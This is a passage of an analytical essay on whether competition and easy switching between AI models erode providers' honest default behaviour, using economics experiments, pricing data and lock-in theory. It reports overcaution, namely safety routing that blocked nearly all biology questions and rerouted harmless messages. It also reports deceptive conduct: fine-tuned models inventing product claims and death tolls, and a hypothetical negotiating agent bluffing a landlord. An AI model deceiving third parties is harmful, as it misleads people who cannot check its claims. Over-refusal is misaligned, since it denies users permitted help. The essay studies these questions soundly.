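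Shleifer proposes a mechanism and illustrates it, but he doesn't measure how much of the bad conduct competition caused. He is also hopeful, because he expects competition to make societies richer and richer people to pay more for ethical conduct. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for this in a laboratory market, where raising consumers' incomes increased the share of their purchases that were socially responsible. That is a reason to expect *w* to grow over the long run, but it does little to help a provider that has to match a rival's price this quarter.

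In *The Morality of Markets* (2023), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole raise the most serious theoretical objection. They accept that buyers may prefer an unethical supplier and that a scrupulous one may therefore lose business, but they show that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically suppliers behave.

A numerical example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose making an agent more honest puts off as many buyers as a 1 percent price rise would. In a market where buyers rarely switch, the supplier loses 2 percent of its sales, and a supplier facing that response maximises profit with a margin of 50 percent of the price. Honesty therefore costs it profit equal to 1 percent of revenue. In a market where buyers switch easily, the supplier loses 10 percent of its sales, but competition has already driven the margin down to 10 percent, so the lost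 profit is again 1 percent of revenue. Easier switching makes each customer more likely to leave but less profitable to keep, and the two effects cancel.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must erode ethics, but it relies on prices adjusting freely and on suppliers caring about harm in proportion to how much they sell. It also relies on the cost of better conduct rising in step with output, which fits AI models poorly because a provider trains a default into a model once. It fails when suppliers with different scruples compete so hard that some can't cover their costs.

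Dewatripont and Tirole analyse that last case too, and reach a result close to the pessimists' position. If buyers gain from unethical supply, a scrupulous supplier has to offer a lower price to compensate. As competition intensifies, prices approach cost and it can no longer offer that discount, so it must lower its standards to keep its customers. In the limit, every supplier behaves like the least ethical one, which they call a "race to the supplier ethical bottom". They find that one profit-seeking entrant is enough to lower standards in a market made up entirely of non-profits.

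Ao and Wu's comparison showed that AI providers differ in the limits they set, so the second result seems to fit the market better than the first. Its main weakness is that it assumes all suppliers have the same costs and face the same demand. No supplier in the model has a better product, so the model leaves out the quality lead that did much to protect the default in the logit example.

Competition can also make AI safer in some respects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that its safety work creates for the agencies. However, the model counts an accident only if it harms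 the agency through lost reputation or a penalty, so it would leave out any harm to a landlord who never finds out about the bluff.

A more optimistic theory has the same gap. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which a user can do as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the AI companies' goals comes close to the user's own. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals, and finds that the result can fail when providers have to offer everyone the same model. In both papers, success means that users get what they want. So if the firm wants a lower rent and doesn't mind how its agent gets it, a market that served users perfectly would supply the bluffing agent.

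### Experiments on competition and morals

Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a small market in a Zurich laboratory to test whether buyers pay extra for a product that harms no one, and whether they pay less when sellers compete harder. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who played 24 rounds for money. A product was worth 50 points to the buyer. Sellers could make a harmful version at no cost, but each sale of it took 60 points from a bystander. A harmless version cost 10 points to make. If everyone had been selfish, buyers would have bought only the harmful version, at a price of about zero.

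Of the products sold, 44 percent were harmless, and that share held steady. Buyers paid about 2.7 points extra for them in the first six rounds and 4.8 in the last six, so by the end buyers and sellers were splitting the added cost roughly equally. Bartling and Weber then ran markets with eight sellers. Prices fell, as expected, and the harmless share rose to 54 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant. That result counts against the idea that more competition among sellers is enough to reduce restraint. One explanation they suggest is that lower prices left buyers with more to spend on sparing the bystander.

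The experiment also gives a rough idea of how large *w* might be. Bartling and Weber fitted a logit model to the buyers' choices and found that they gave their own payoff about 11 times as much weight as the bystander's. A buyer with those weights would give up 60 ÷ 11.3, or about 5.3 points, to prevent a loss of 60. This was enough to sustain a good part of the market because preventing the harm cost only 10 points and sellers absorbed some of that. In the lease example, avoiding the harm costs as much as the harm itself, because the bluff takes $500 a month from the landlord and gives it to the firm. At the same weights, the firm would pay about $44 a month to spare the landlord, which leaves $456 for the other terms to cover. That figure is only illustrative, since it extrapolates from students playing for small sums, but it shows how people can care about strangers and still switch.

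The experiment also bears on buyers who lose a default without noticing. In some markets, buyers saw only the prices unless they chose to find out which products were harmful. They looked 73 percent of the time when the information was free and 42 percent of the time when it cost one point. Those who didn't look almost always bought the harmful product, presumably because it was cheaper. The overall share of harmless products dropped only to about 40 percent, but these buyers could learn the exact harm by clicking a button. A developer who compares models on a gateway sees prices and benchmark scores, and would have to run tests to learn how each model treats the other side in a negotiation.

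FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015). The level of restraint depends on the setting, though. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling said that harmless products had a smaller market share in China, and that this share rose to nearly 50 percent when participants discussed the issue beforehand.

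Other experiments had suggested the opposite. In a well-known study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Bartling and Weber object that every trade in that market killed a mouse, because there was no harmless product to buy. The disagreement might therefore result from differences in experimental design, which a much larger project set out to examine.

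Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams around the world to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the 95 designs submitted, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to them. One design measured how much people exaggerated the number of puzzles they had solved. Participants earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported, and in the competitive version they also won a 70-pence bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. Other designs measured gifts to charity or generosity to other players.

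Across all 45 designs combined, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations in the standardised analysis (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would act less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Even this may be too high, since leaving out four designs in which the two groups had dropped out at different rates lowers the estimated effect to about 0.07 standard deviations. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no good evidence of any effect.

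The results also varied across designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single new study of the same question with a randomly chosen design could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, which is a reason for caution about both the Zurich market and the mouse results. One participating team reported in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of its competition became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The finding was exploratory and the team had not replicated it. If it holds up, the providers and buyers most likely to abandon restraint would be those already falling behind.

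These experiments test whether competing makes people behave worse, which the argument about switching costs doesn't require. A firm whose willingness to pay $44 a month to spare its landlord never changes will still stay when moving costs $500 a month and leave when it costs $50. A small average effect on morals is therefore weak evidence against erosion. However, in 26 of the 45 designs immoral conduct helped participants win, which is close to the situation the pessimists describe. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that competition did more damage in those designs, although they had limited power to detect a difference.

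### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou directly tested how competition affects language models. Their paper's title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses an ancient god who demanded sacrifices as a symbol of competition that makes people give up what they value. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

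For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, read both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked new messages from the original and trained models for problems such as claims the product description didn't support.

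The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns give the average relative change across both models and both training methods, first for the main audience and then for a second audience that El and Zou described only by traits such as age, education and income.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average change, main audience | Average change, second audience |
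|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

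With the main audience, nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. Some of the changes were small but mattered because they were false. The original pitch for a watch case made no claim about its material, but the pitch from the model trained on text feedback called it silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A trained model also raised the death toll in a report of a bombing from 78 to 80.

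The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 percent under text feedback, or about four more flagged pitches in every thousand. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from Llama models trained by different methods. The model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, so the gain means the trained model won about 56 percent of contests against the original.

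That gain carries over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. But the same training raised Llama's misrepresentation by only about three pitches in a thousand, far too few to account for a six-point advantage. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing, or at least from writing that GPT-4o didn't flag as misrepresentation. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57 percent but its sales win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

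This weakens the claim that markets reward deception, but it supports the broader case for erosion. The pressure to win seems to have made the models less honest as a by-product, even where honesty would have put them at little disadvantage. The results with the second audience are a bigger problem for El and Zou's conclusion. The trained models got better at winning that audience's approval by at least as much on average, yet disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populism and misrepresentation rose with both audiences. El and Zou accept that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and on which problem they measure. They also note that real readers can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication, which their simulated readers mostly could not. Both models are also small, so larger ones with more safety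 training may be less affected.

El and Zou retrained their models, while a buyer on a gateway chooses among finished ones, but the selection works in a similar way. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message the audience preferred, and a router trained on buyers' results favours the models that produced good results. A provider that tuned its next model on the answers its paying customers liked best would come even closer to the experiment, and its model's prosocial default could weaken before any customer switched.

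## The case that a provider can keep its default when customers can leave

A provider can follow its customers' tastes less closely if they have other strong reasons to stay. In the logit example, a quality lead worth $500 a month more than offset the loss of switching costs. People who think a restrained provider can survive easy switching argue that such advantages are common. They also argue that moving an agent takes far more work than editing a setting, and that some buyers who can switch easily will choose a more considerate agent.

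### Better products and different products

Suppose the design firm would pay up to $500 a month more for its provider's model than for the best rival's, because the model makes fewer mistakes with contracts. The provider could charge the full $500 extra, or it could charge only $100 extra and keep a default that costs the firm $400 a month. The firm has no reason to leave in either case, but the provider earns $400 a month less if it keeps the default. A better product therefore lets the provider keep the default without losing the customer, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

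A product can also keep customers by differing from its rivals. One firm likes how a model writes, while another trusts the provider with its data. The $200 scale in the logit formula represented these differences in preference. The table below uses a scale of $600, a switching cost of $50 and no quality lead on either side.

| Scale | Share staying with the $400 default | Share staying if the default cost nothing |
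|---|---|---|
| $200 | 15% | 56% |
| $600 | 36% | 52% |

With the larger scale, a provider that drops its default keeps about one and a half times as many customers as one that doesn't, compared with nearly four times as many at $200. A $500 switching cost gave about the same protection. So if buyers differ enough in what they want, most of the switching costs can disappear and a provider will still have only a modest incentive to drop its default.

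Prices suggest that buyers see large differences between models. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi's commentary on the pricing study by Demirer and colleagues, reports that benchmark scores alone explain only about 10 percent of the variation in price across some 150 combinations of model and seller. The company that made the model explains a further 13 percentage points, even after the study accounts for the model's age, context length and other features. The commentator concludes that a provider's advantage may rest on "trust, safety posture, and other intangibles".

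The commentator lists safety posture alongside uptime, customer support and privacy as possible reasons, and the regressions can't separate them. A model may also be priced high because it is expensive to run, which would leave the provider less of that price to spend on restraint.

### The glass slipper finding

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used records of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic to look for signs that customers settle on a model. For each model, they grouped users into cohorts by the month they first tried it and calculated what share of each cohort was still using it in each later month. Users who stopped and later came back counted as retained again.

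| Model | What happened to its users |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | About 40% of the May 2025 cohort remained after five months, far more than in later cohorts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 40% of the June 2025 cohort remained after five months, far more than in later cohorts |
| GPT-4o mini | The July 2024 cohort stayed, while all later cohorts left quickly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick | No cohort stayed |
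| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Some users left and then returned |

The figures vary slightly between publications. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) puts the Gemini cohort at almost 35 percent after five months and the Claude cohort at roughly 40 percent after four months.

The name comes from the explanation, which compares developers to the prince's servants trying the slipper on one foot after another. A developer has a valuable task that no model can do well and tries each new release on it. When a model can do it, the developer builds a product around that model and stops looking. People who arrive later either have easier tasks or are still searching, so they gradually leave. If this is right, the first provider to solve a hard problem keeps those customers for some time, and they keep using its default.

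Even in the best cohorts, about 60 percent of users had left by the fifth month. At a steady rate, that would mean losing about 17 percent of the remaining users each month, with only 11 percent left after a year. The claim that these customers are loyal therefore depends on departures slowing down. The data ended in November 2025, so they cover only five months for the June cohort.

The measure can also overstate or understate retention. A developer who has moved nearly everything to a rival still counts as retained if they send one request a month. But a developer who has moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model counts as lost, although Anthropic still sets the agent's default. The researchers couldn't see what users wrote, so they inferred the fit from the shape of the curves, but people who try a model in its launch month may just be more committed developers.

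Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter, and the other two worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invested early in OpenRouter. OpenRouter benefits if people believe its traffic represents the whole market, and a16z benefits if they believe AI companies can keep their early customers. In her essay, Aubakirova advises founders and investors to look for cohorts of early customers who stay. But OpenRouter sells the ability to switch, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many developers stay.

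The study doesn't address restraint. Programming was the largest category of use, and it seldom brings an agent into contact with third parties, so most of these customers probably gave up very little by staying with a considerate model. Their loyalty is weak evidence that a firm would stay if its agent kept losing negotiations.

Aubakirova and colleagues themselves raise the strongest objection to relying on product differences. They think a model can win this kind of loyalty only while it is ahead, and that the chance of doing so "declines sharply" as rivals catch up. They also expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as models converge in quality. A provider would then need a new lead every few months to keep the same default. Differences in taste might last longer, but a provider can cater to them with a more aggressive agent as well as with a more considerate one.

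### What a buyer still has to redo

Aubakirova says that moving a product built around one model to another takes retraining and engineering work, and puts quality at risk. For an agent, part of that work is rewriting instructions. The design firm may have added a line telling its model to stop apologising in every email. A model without that habit might sound curt if given the same line. Agent Skills' *OpenRouter Multi-Provider*, a community guide for developers, recommends testing important prompts on each model and adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request.

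Testing can take longer than rewriting. Suppose the firm wants to be 95 percent confident that a new model misreads fewer than 2 percent of leases. The model must read about 150 of them without a mistake, because a model that misread 2 percent would pass that test about 5 percent of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). If an employee needs ten minutes to check each answer, the test takes 25 hours. At $60 an hour it costs $1,500, or $125 a month if the firm keeps the new model for a year. That is enough to deter the firm from switching for small savings, but far too little to keep it with a provider whose default costs it $400 a month.

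Changing models in the middle of a task means losing the discount for cached text. Sellers charge less for text a model has already processed because they store the results, but another model can't use those results and has to process the text again at full price. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens for new text and 30 cents for cached text. An agent with a 200,000-token history of emails and drafts pays 6 cents to process it again at each step. If the agent switches to another model with the same prices, the first step costs 60 cents, which is 54 cents more. A router that changes models often during long tasks could lose much of its expected saving this way. Changing models between tasks loses little, because sellers usually delete cached text after minutes or hours.

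Comparing prices per token can also mislead. OpenRouter warns that models divide text into tokens differently, so the same request can produce different token counts. If a rival model costs $2.60 per million tokens but splits the firm's leases into 20 percent more tokens, text that cost $3 to process with the old model will cost $3.12 with the rival.

If a firm keeps its agent's notes in its own database, it can change providers without losing them, because they are ordinary text that any model can read. Notes stored in a provider's app may not transfer unless the firm can export them. Providers have an interest in helping new customers bring their notes with them, and Anthropic offers a way to import memory into Claude.

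Some models also work best with their maker's own tools. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5, specifically for its coding agent, Codex. A model trained this way may perform worse in another company's framework. But even when a tool and a model are closely matched, developers can replace the model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers who run Anthropic's coding agent on cheaper models, including OpenAI's, to save money.

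Finally, a buyer who moves to an open-weight model has to choose a host. *OpenRouter plugin*, part of the guide to the AI application framework Genkit, notes that sellers of the same model differ in price, speed and data policy. Its sample code selects the cheapest seller that doesn't collect the customer's data. Some hosts also compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can change its answers, so test results from one host may not hold for another.

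All this takes more work than editing a settings file, but the firm has to do much of it only the first time it switches. It can reuse its 150 leases and their correct answers to test the next model it considers, and it can have an AI agent rewrite the instructions and mark most of the tests. The larger weakness of this argument is that new customers have nothing to redo. Aubakirova reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion tokens in a year. Even if every existing customer had stayed with the same model at the same volume, any provider could have competed for at least nine tenths of the later traffic.

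### Customers who leave for a more considerate agent

Easy switching also helps buyers who are unhappy with an aggressive agent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers can respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it (exit) or complain to the seller (voice). Both responses show the seller that something is wrong, and complaints also show what it is.

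Leaving and complaining can interfere with each other. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained the loudest moved their goods by road, and the government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to improve.

The same process could help a provider with a prosocial default. If the buyers who most resent the agent's restraint leave early, the provider gets fewer demands to relax it and keeps customers who like it or don't mind. Buyers who want a considerate agent can also switch to this provider from aggressive rivals. The provider could serve that group for years without winning the rest of the market.

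But a default can survive in this way while most third parties do worse. Suppose two providers start with half the market each, and only one makes its agents considerate by default, which costs a buyer $400 a month. Among each provider's buyers, 20 percent would pay $600 a month for a considerate agent and the rest would pay nothing. A buyer who wants a considerate agent but has an aggressive one would gain $200 a month by switching, while a buyer who doesn't care and has a considerate one would gain $400. If switching costs $500 a month, nobody switches, and half of all agents are considerate. If it costs $50, every buyer ends up with the provider they prefer, and only 20 percent of agents are considerate. The considerate provider stays in business, but a landlord's chance of meeting an agent that bluffs rises from 50 to 80 percent.

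If 60 percent of buyers had wanted restraint, easier switching would have raised the share of considerate agents from 50 to 60 percent. In this example, easier switching helps third parties only if more buyers want restraint than already have it. Those buyers also need at least one provider that offers it and some way to recognise it. Hirschman warned that when competing sellers share the same fault, dissatisfied customers may just move from one to another.

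Competition authorities favour easy exit for other reasons. In its 2023 review of the large models behind AI products, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that buyers should be able to switch between models or use several. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) give the economic case for such policies in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Incompatible products tie customers to one seller, which often raises profits even when it makes the market less efficient. Dominant firms gain most, so they "probably seek incompatibility too often".

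For agents, portability would mean that buyers can export an agent's memory and instructions, connect their tools through shared standards such as MCP, and use any framework without a penalty. This would help a considerate newcomer as much as an aggressive one. But the authorities' argument is about what buyers pay and get, and the right to leave applies to honest agents as well as deceitful ones.

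The landlord can use neither of Hirschman's remedies, exit and voice. He isn't the provider's customer, so he can't take his business elsewhere, and he probably doesn't know which model wrote the email he would want to complain about. He has to rely on buyers who value restraint for their own reasons. Bartling and Weber's results suggested that few buyers would choose restraint out of concern for strangers alone when it is expensive. A firm that will negotiate with the same landlord again has more reason to care. Public reaction to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some evidence on whether other customers care too.

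### How providers make leaving harder

A provider can also try to keep customers without depending on their goodwill. Anthropic charges by the token, but it also sells Claude subscriptions with a flat monthly price and a cap on use, which can be much cheaper for heavy users. In 2026 it restricted the use of these subscriptions with other companies' agent software, often called harnesses.

It began with a technical block on programs that connected to Claude by pretending to be Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses and rivals* reports that users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, were among those who lost access. Anthropic's main stated reason was that these harnesses caused bugs and made the service unstable. Anthropic then told customers by email that subscriptions would stop covering outside harnesses from 4 April,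 starting with OpenClaw, another open-source agent. One customer posted the email on the forum Hacker News under the heading *Tell HN*. Subscribers could still use these tools with their Claude accounts if they paid separately for "extra usage".

Anthropic later announced further changes but put them on hold. A notice dated 15 June in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that, for now, use of third-party apps and of the company's own kit for building agents still counts towards the normal subscription limits. However, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a customer's blog post from 6 July, reproduces a warning in an outside tool called Pi that Anthropic would bill use of the tool by the token and not count it towards the plan.

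In November, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still restricted the subscription login to ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other applications. Outside developers may not offer that login in their products or send requests through their users' personal plans, and Anthropic may enforce this without notice. These terms are hard to reconcile with the June notice, so a subscriber who relies on an outside tool can't count on continued access at the subscription price. According to the same page, the plans' advertised limits assume ordinary individual use. This suggests a motive besides lock-in, since an agent that runs all day can cost far more to serve than a person who types questions.

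Since October 2026, some subscriptions have also included API credit, which customers can use with outside frameworks. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for individuals on the Max plans and up to $500 for a team. The credit expires each month and doesn't cover Claude models on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds, so customers can use it only when Anthropic is the host.

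A buyer who pays by the token can still use Claude in any framework or leave for another provider. For subscribers, the restriction raises the price of combining Claude with someone else's tool, which could backfire. Suppose a developer pays $200 a month for a subscription and uses it in OpenClaw for work that would cost $1,000 by the token. A rival's model would cost $300 for the same work. Before the restriction, the developer saves $100 by staying with Claude. Afterwards, the developer has to pay $1,000, give up OpenClaw or switch to the rival. Someone more attached to the tool than to the model will switch, and their agent will no longer have Anthropic's default.

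Google has also banned paying users of its coding product Antigravity for connecting outside agents, according to complaints in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on its developer forum. The users ask for temporary limits on heavy use instead, and one writes that the bans make the subscription hard to justify. These complaints come from a few affected users, so they don't show how common the bans were or how many customers left.

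A provider can also sell the model bundled with the software that runs the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Managed Agents. Buyers who build on such a system may have to replace much more than a model's name when they leave. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a version that companies can run on their own computers or in their own cloud accounts.

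That version lets a customer control the servers and databases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the version can also send model requests "to Anthropic or other providers". If those providers offer rival models, the bundle is much easier to leave than it looks. But Anthropic's terms for Claude Code use "inference provider" for clouds, such as Amazon's, that host Claude. Customers may therefore only be choosing who hosts Claude, in which case Anthropic would still set the default.

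### Which defaults lock-in protects

Lock-in can make customers accept a considerate provider's restraint, but it may also leave them stuck if the provider abandons that restraint. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that when switching is expensive, a buyer in effect commits to a long series of purchases, but contracts seldom fix all the future prices and qualities. The seller therefore gains power over the buyer after the first sale. An agent's default behaviour is one of the qualities a contract may leave open. A firm that chose a model for its honesty and spent months building around it could find that the next version states guesses as facts.

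Lock-in may also not give a provider extra money to spend on restraint. In the simplest models that Klemperer describes, sellers give up the gains in advance by competing for new customers. If leaving will cost the design firm $6,000, each provider will offer it up to $6,000 in introductory discounts and recover the money through higher prices later. Over the whole relationship, the firm pays what it would have paid without switching costs, and the provider earns no more. A firm that foresees the $400 monthly cost of honest negotiation will ask the considerate provider for an even larger discount.

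Klemperer thinks competition rarely works this neatly. Most theoretical models and the few laboratory experiments suggest that switching costs raise profits, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. So a provider with locked-in customers probably earns some extra profit, whatever its default.

That provider can still lose market share as the market grows. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a seller that has to charge old and new customers the same price sets it high to profit from the old ones, so newcomers to the market win the new customers. Providers that publish a single price per token are in roughly this position. If a provider has 80 percent of the market and never loses a customer, but the market doubles and every new buyer chooses a rival, its share falls to 40 percent. A considerate provider could therefore keep all its customers while most agents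 come to follow its rivals' defaults. Switching costs also make it hard for a newcomer to win over many of a rival's existing customers, even if the newcomer's agents treat people better.

Lock-in matters only for defaults that cost the buyer something. A firm has no reason to leave an agent whose bluffs save it money, even if they harm third parties. Honest negotiation can cost the firm money, and so can an agent that steers it towards the provider's other paid services or uses more tokens than a task needs. If leaving costs the firm $500 a month, the provider can impose up to $500 a month in either kind of cost before the firm gains by switching. Only the steering and extra token use earn the provider money, so a provider that cares only about profit would use lock-in to overcharge its customers, and landlords would gain nothing from it.

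## The case for setting the default in routers, frameworks or law

Lock-in keeps customers with a provider whatever its default is, so it protects landlords only if that default happens to be honest. A rule requiring honesty from every model would protect them even if buyers switched daily. In the logit example with a switching cost of $50, a provider that alone imposed the default, which cost each buyer $400, kept 15 percent of its buyers. If the rival's agents had to be just as honest, a buyer would lose the $400 with either provider, so the default would no longer affect the choice between them and the provider would keep 56 percent.

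Buyers might want such a rule. Suppose it binds a share *g* of the agents in the lease game. Those agents are candid with everyone, and the rest mislead. Bound agents average 3*g* points per meeting, compared with 1 for every agent when there is no rule, so their buyers do better than they would without it once it covers more than a third of agents. But misleading still scores higher at any level of coverage, so each buyer would gain by using an agent the rule doesn't bind. The rule therefore needs wide coverage and some way to stop buyers from avoiding it.

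### Account-wide rules on gateways

OpenRouter already enforces rules that still apply when the model changes. An organisation's administrator can cap spending, allow only certain models or hosts, and exclude hosts that keep copies of the data. OpenRouter calls a set of these rules a guardrail. When several guardrails apply, a request must satisfy all of them. If one allows hosts A, B and C and another allows A and B, requests can go only to A or B. Customers can set all this up without changing their code, according to the company's announcement, *Guardrails* (Moberg, 2026).

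The design firm could use this to enforce a crude rule on conduct. It could run several models through mock negotiations and allow only the three that never invented an offer. A developer who later tried to use a cheaper model that wasn't on the list would get an error. But the administrator who writes the list can also delete it, so it protects the landlord only as long as the firm chooses to keep it.

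OpenRouter's content filters can't catch a bluff, because they scan the model's input for things like card numbers and known tricks for hijacking an agent, and the invented offer appears in its output. Other gateway software can check the output too. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists add-ons that inspect a model's replies, and one from the security company Akto also inspects tool calls made through MCP. A check of tool calls could stop an email before the mail tool sends it.

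Deciding which emails to stop is harder. "We have another offer at $500 less" is honest if the firm has the offer, so the checker needs access to the firm's records. It also needs a written standard that separates lying from ordinary bargaining, such as not revealing an upper limit, and a way to tell whether the recipient is outside the firm. The gateway also has to treat a blocked email as final, because an ordinary fallback would pass the request to the next model, which might write the email instead.

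Such a checker would also make mistakes that hurt the buyer. Suppose 2 percent of emails contain an invented claim, and the checker blocks 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 emails, it would block 18 dishonest ones and 49 honest ones.

An agent framework may be a better place for the check, because it holds the agent's instructions and carries out its tool calls. Its developers could include a standing instruction not to invent facts, and they could have the framework hold every email to an outside address until the checker had passed it. Both measures would stay in place when the buyer changed models. But goose and OpenCode are open-source, so a buyer who disliked either measure could remove it or have a coding agent do so.

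### Providers' own safety routing

Some AI companies already apply rules that override a customer's choice among their own models. If someone using Claude Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps asks for help with a cyberattack, or with much of virology or drug design, the app passes the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the app tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, but they can't opt out of the rule, so a request that triggers it pauses the conversation instead.

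Anthropic originally hid one of these switches. A 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. AI researchers objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company apologised and made the switch visible within days of the model's release in June, but kept the restriction.

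False alarms were a larger nuisance. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic had accepted the early errors because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but nearly as many would be hard to justify if the benefit were saving a landlord $500 a month.

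OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a routing default that protects the user. ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison quotes that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

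Many users were angry when they noticed the switch. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered it, and that users weren't notified. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". OpenAI also faced a hostile Q&A on Reddit. The Decoder cautions that the people there are unusually engaged and technical, and that most ChatGPT users never explore the model options.

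The complaints at both companies were mostly about secrecy and overreach, which suggests a visible, narrow rule would meet less resistance. But neither company's routing covers rivals' models or checks how an agent treats the other side of a deal.

### Why a gateway might not want the job

A default set in a gateway can cover many providers. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) describes OpenRouter as a strategic control point that influences which providers receive requests. But OpenRouter charges a percentage fee, so it loses revenue whenever a customer takes a blocked request elsewhere.

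A buyer who dislikes one gateway's rules can easily switch to another by changing an API address and key, and keep using the same model. Forrester notes that Ramp launched its router, Router.com, on the day Stripe announced its purchase of OpenRouter. A gateway is therefore in a weaker position than a model provider. Switching costs give it little protection, and it can't rely on having a better model because its rivals sell the same ones.

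Companies also present their gateways as neutral. Casado (2026), whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in OpenRouter, calls it "the performant, neutral layer for model routing" in *OpenRouter & Stripe*. Companies would find such a gateway harder to sell if they started judging their customers' negotiating tactics.

An easier step would be to publish a score for each model's treatment of third parties next to its price. Buyers in Bartling and Weber's experiment checked for harm more often when checking was free. A score would help the buyers who care without driving the others away, but it wouldn't bind anyone.

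### What the law requires

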